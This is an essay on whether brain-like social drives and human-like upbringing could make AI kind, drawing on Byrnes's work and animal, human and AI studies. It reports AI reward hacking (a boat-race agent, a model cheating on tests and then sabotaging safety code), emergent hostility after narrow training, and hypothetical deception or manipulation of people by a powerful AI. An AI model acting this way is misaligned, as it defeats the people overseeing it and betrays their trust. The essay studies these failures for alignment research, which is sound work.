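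A program that was supposed to win a boat race never finished, because it could score more points by spinning in a circle and collecting power-ups. An animal in its place might have become tired, hungry or bored.

Opposing drives seem to stop animals from pursuing one thing without limit. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, for example, food becomes unpleasant once an animal has had too much, and thirst makes a meal less rewarding. But a crocodile also balances hunger, fear and the need for warmth, and it isn't kind. Having many drives may therefore explain moderation better than it explains concern for others, which probably depends on which drives the animal has.

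### Intelligence without the usual concern for others

People with psychopathy feel much less empathy and remorse than most people, and many of them manipulate others and ignore rules. Psychopathy is at most weakly related to IQ. People with it can learn a language, hold a job and work out what others are thinking, so intelligence and a human upbringing don't guarantee that someone will care about other people.

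Part of the difference appears to be innate. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues studied teachers' ratings of callousness in seven-year-old twins. Among the most callous children, genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference from the average child, and growing up in the same home accounted for almost none of it.

This fits Byrnes's view that social drives matter, but it doesn't show that the missing part is a reward. Brain studies of psychopathy have found differences in the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, but Byrnes places the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The fault could be in a predictor that learns from innate signals, or in what draws a person's attention.

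A 2013 experiment by Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues makes attention a real possibility. The researchers scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men as the men watched films of hands caressing or hitting each other. Areas involved in a person's own feelings responded less in the offenders. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders could apparently empathize but were less inclined to do so unprompted.

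Whatever the cause, people with psychopathy still feel hunger, pain, curiosity and most other human drives. A small change to the innate specification may therefore have a large effect on how someone treats others, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy human drives approximately. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically understand 20% of the social circuitry and that this could explain 80% of human social behavior. The values of an AI built from that understanding would depend heavily on what the researchers missed.

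### A body, a childhood and people of equal power

Byrnes's proposal for a kind AI has two ingredients, suitable social drives and suitable experience. Research on Romanian orphanages shows how much experience can matter. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children from institutions to foster care or to the usual care, which for most meant staying in an institution. At three and a half, about 49% of the foster children had a secure attachment to a caregiver, compared with about 18% of the others. Because the assignment was random, genes are very unlikely to explain the difference.

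An AI probably wouldn't grow up in a human body, in a human community, at human speed. Developers could predict its behavior from ours if it were like a person in every respect, but Byrnes thinks they will need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and nobody has one.

He discusses a 2017 proposal by Jilk and colleagues to give an AI human social instincts and then raise it in a loving family. He thinks this would probably work as a source of experience, though he doubts a family is necessary. He also warns that the AI would keep learning after it left home. Children often drop their parents' habits after moving to a distant city, and an AI might similarly settle into whatever behavior suited its rewards. But it might take irreversible actions or rewrite its own code while its early training still strongly influenced it.

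Having a body that can come to harm may matter too. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* reports on University of Southern California researchers who think AI may need a sense of personal vulnerability. But vulnerability alone was not enough in Yoshida and Man's simulation, where an agent that had to keep itself fed and could read its partner's needs did little to help until the researchers added those needs to its own reward.

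Culture affects which values people can form. According to *Computational anatomy of human values*, a person's culture and history largely determine how concepts such as honor and cruelty are related, while rewards help mark them as good or bad. Later reflection can also rearrange these concepts. An AI with human drives but a very different education might therefore approve of things we would find strange.

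Power could be the most important difference. People who want others to think well of them usually have to behave decently, because their neighbors can catch them lying and shame them. A far more powerful AI with the same wish could deceive people without risk, or manipulate them into admiring it.

Byrnes has argued both sides of this question. He is honest partly because he imagines the shame of getting caught, which suggests he might be less honest if he could never be caught. But he also takes pride in being honest, and would rather annoy someone than say something false. Other people try to live up to a religious figure or even a cartoon character, who can't be manipulated into approving of them. He concludes that motives like these could survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the AI is set up correctly. History has few good test cases, because even dictators depend on other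 people.

### Should an AI be like us?

An exact copy of human drives would include some that cause cruelty. Byrnes would leave out spite and the lust for power, and he thinks designers could turn down the pleasure people take in others' misfortune and turn up compassion. He expects these changes to have side effects. If compassion were the only social drive, for instance, an AI might decide to keep everyone permanently drugged and blissful. He thinks the wish for approval helps prevent this in people by making them respect what others want, but he doesn't know how strong each drive should be.

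Good designs might not last, either. Byrnes points out that competing companies could be tempted to replace generous AIs with selfish ones.

Useful drives can misfire when surroundings change. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length even though warmer weather now makes the plants they eat grow earlier. Human drives misfire in the same way with processed sugar and social media. An advanced AI might change its surroundings much faster than people have changed theirs, so drives that worked well in testing could soon stop working well.

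*Bounded Alignment* (2025) proposes that an AI's behavior should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and that we shouldn't expect AI to be better than well-behaved people and trained animals. This standard is reasonable for one person but riskier for a system used everywhere. If an AI took a billion actions a day and 99.99% of them were acceptable, 100,000 a day would still be unacceptable.

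### Language models learn from us first

Most of the argument so far concerns AI that would learn its values from rewards, as Byrnes thinks people do. But developers first train today's language models to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. That text contains human opinions, manners and moral arguments, so a model can produce kind answers without any counterpart to an innate wish for company.

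Byrnes emphasizes that people don't imitate each other this way. You may want to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but avoid it if someone you despise does. A language model at this stage of training doesn't need to admire anyone to write a word, because it can do so once it has learned that the word usually comes next.

In 2025, he used some made-up numbers to suggest how much of a model's ability comes from text. Suppose a model has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of writing a correct proof before any training, a 0.1% chance after learning from text, and a 30% chance after all its later training. Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit:

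- Learning from text: log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻⁵⁰) = 156 bits
- Later training: log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.001) = 8 bits

Text therefore supplies about 95% of the improvement. The example is about skill rather than values, and developers have since relied more on later training. But it helps explain why Byrnes thinks later training mostly selects among kinds of behavior a model has already learned.

In Asterisk, Marblestone acknowledges that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. Byrnes expects the most capable AI to depend much more on rewards for success, which he thinks would weaken the influence of human text. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, his 2023 reply to a more hopeful essay, he argued that nearly all of Pope and Belrose's case would fail if developers changed how they train AI. One reader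 of his 2026 essay objected that a model first trained on human text might keep human-like goals even as it learns from rewards.

### Small lessons with wide effects

Experiments on language models show that training on one narrow task can change a model's behavior in many other situations. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. A version of the study published in January 2026 reported rates of up to 50% for some models.

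In a comparison experiment, the model was trained on the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. This training didn't make the model hostile. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of character would write such code, which depended on why the user wanted it.

Another 2025 experiment, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, used data with no obvious meaning. They told one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on 10,000 of these lists. The second model then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. According to Qureshi's summary, the effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model. The same training data can therefore affect different learners differently, which is another reason to doubt that a human reward function would produce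 human-like values in an AI built differently.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the experiment closest to the debate about rewards. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in other situations. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time.

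The researchers repeated the training with instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its bad behavior in other situations fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference.

These results seem to justify Byrnes's concern about faulty rewards, since a flaw in a few programming tests led to sabotage. The hopeful side can point out that a short instruction prevented most of the damage without anyone having to list every kind of sabotage. But the instruction could work only because the model had already learned from human text what permission means. An AI that started with only a compact reward function would lack that knowledge.
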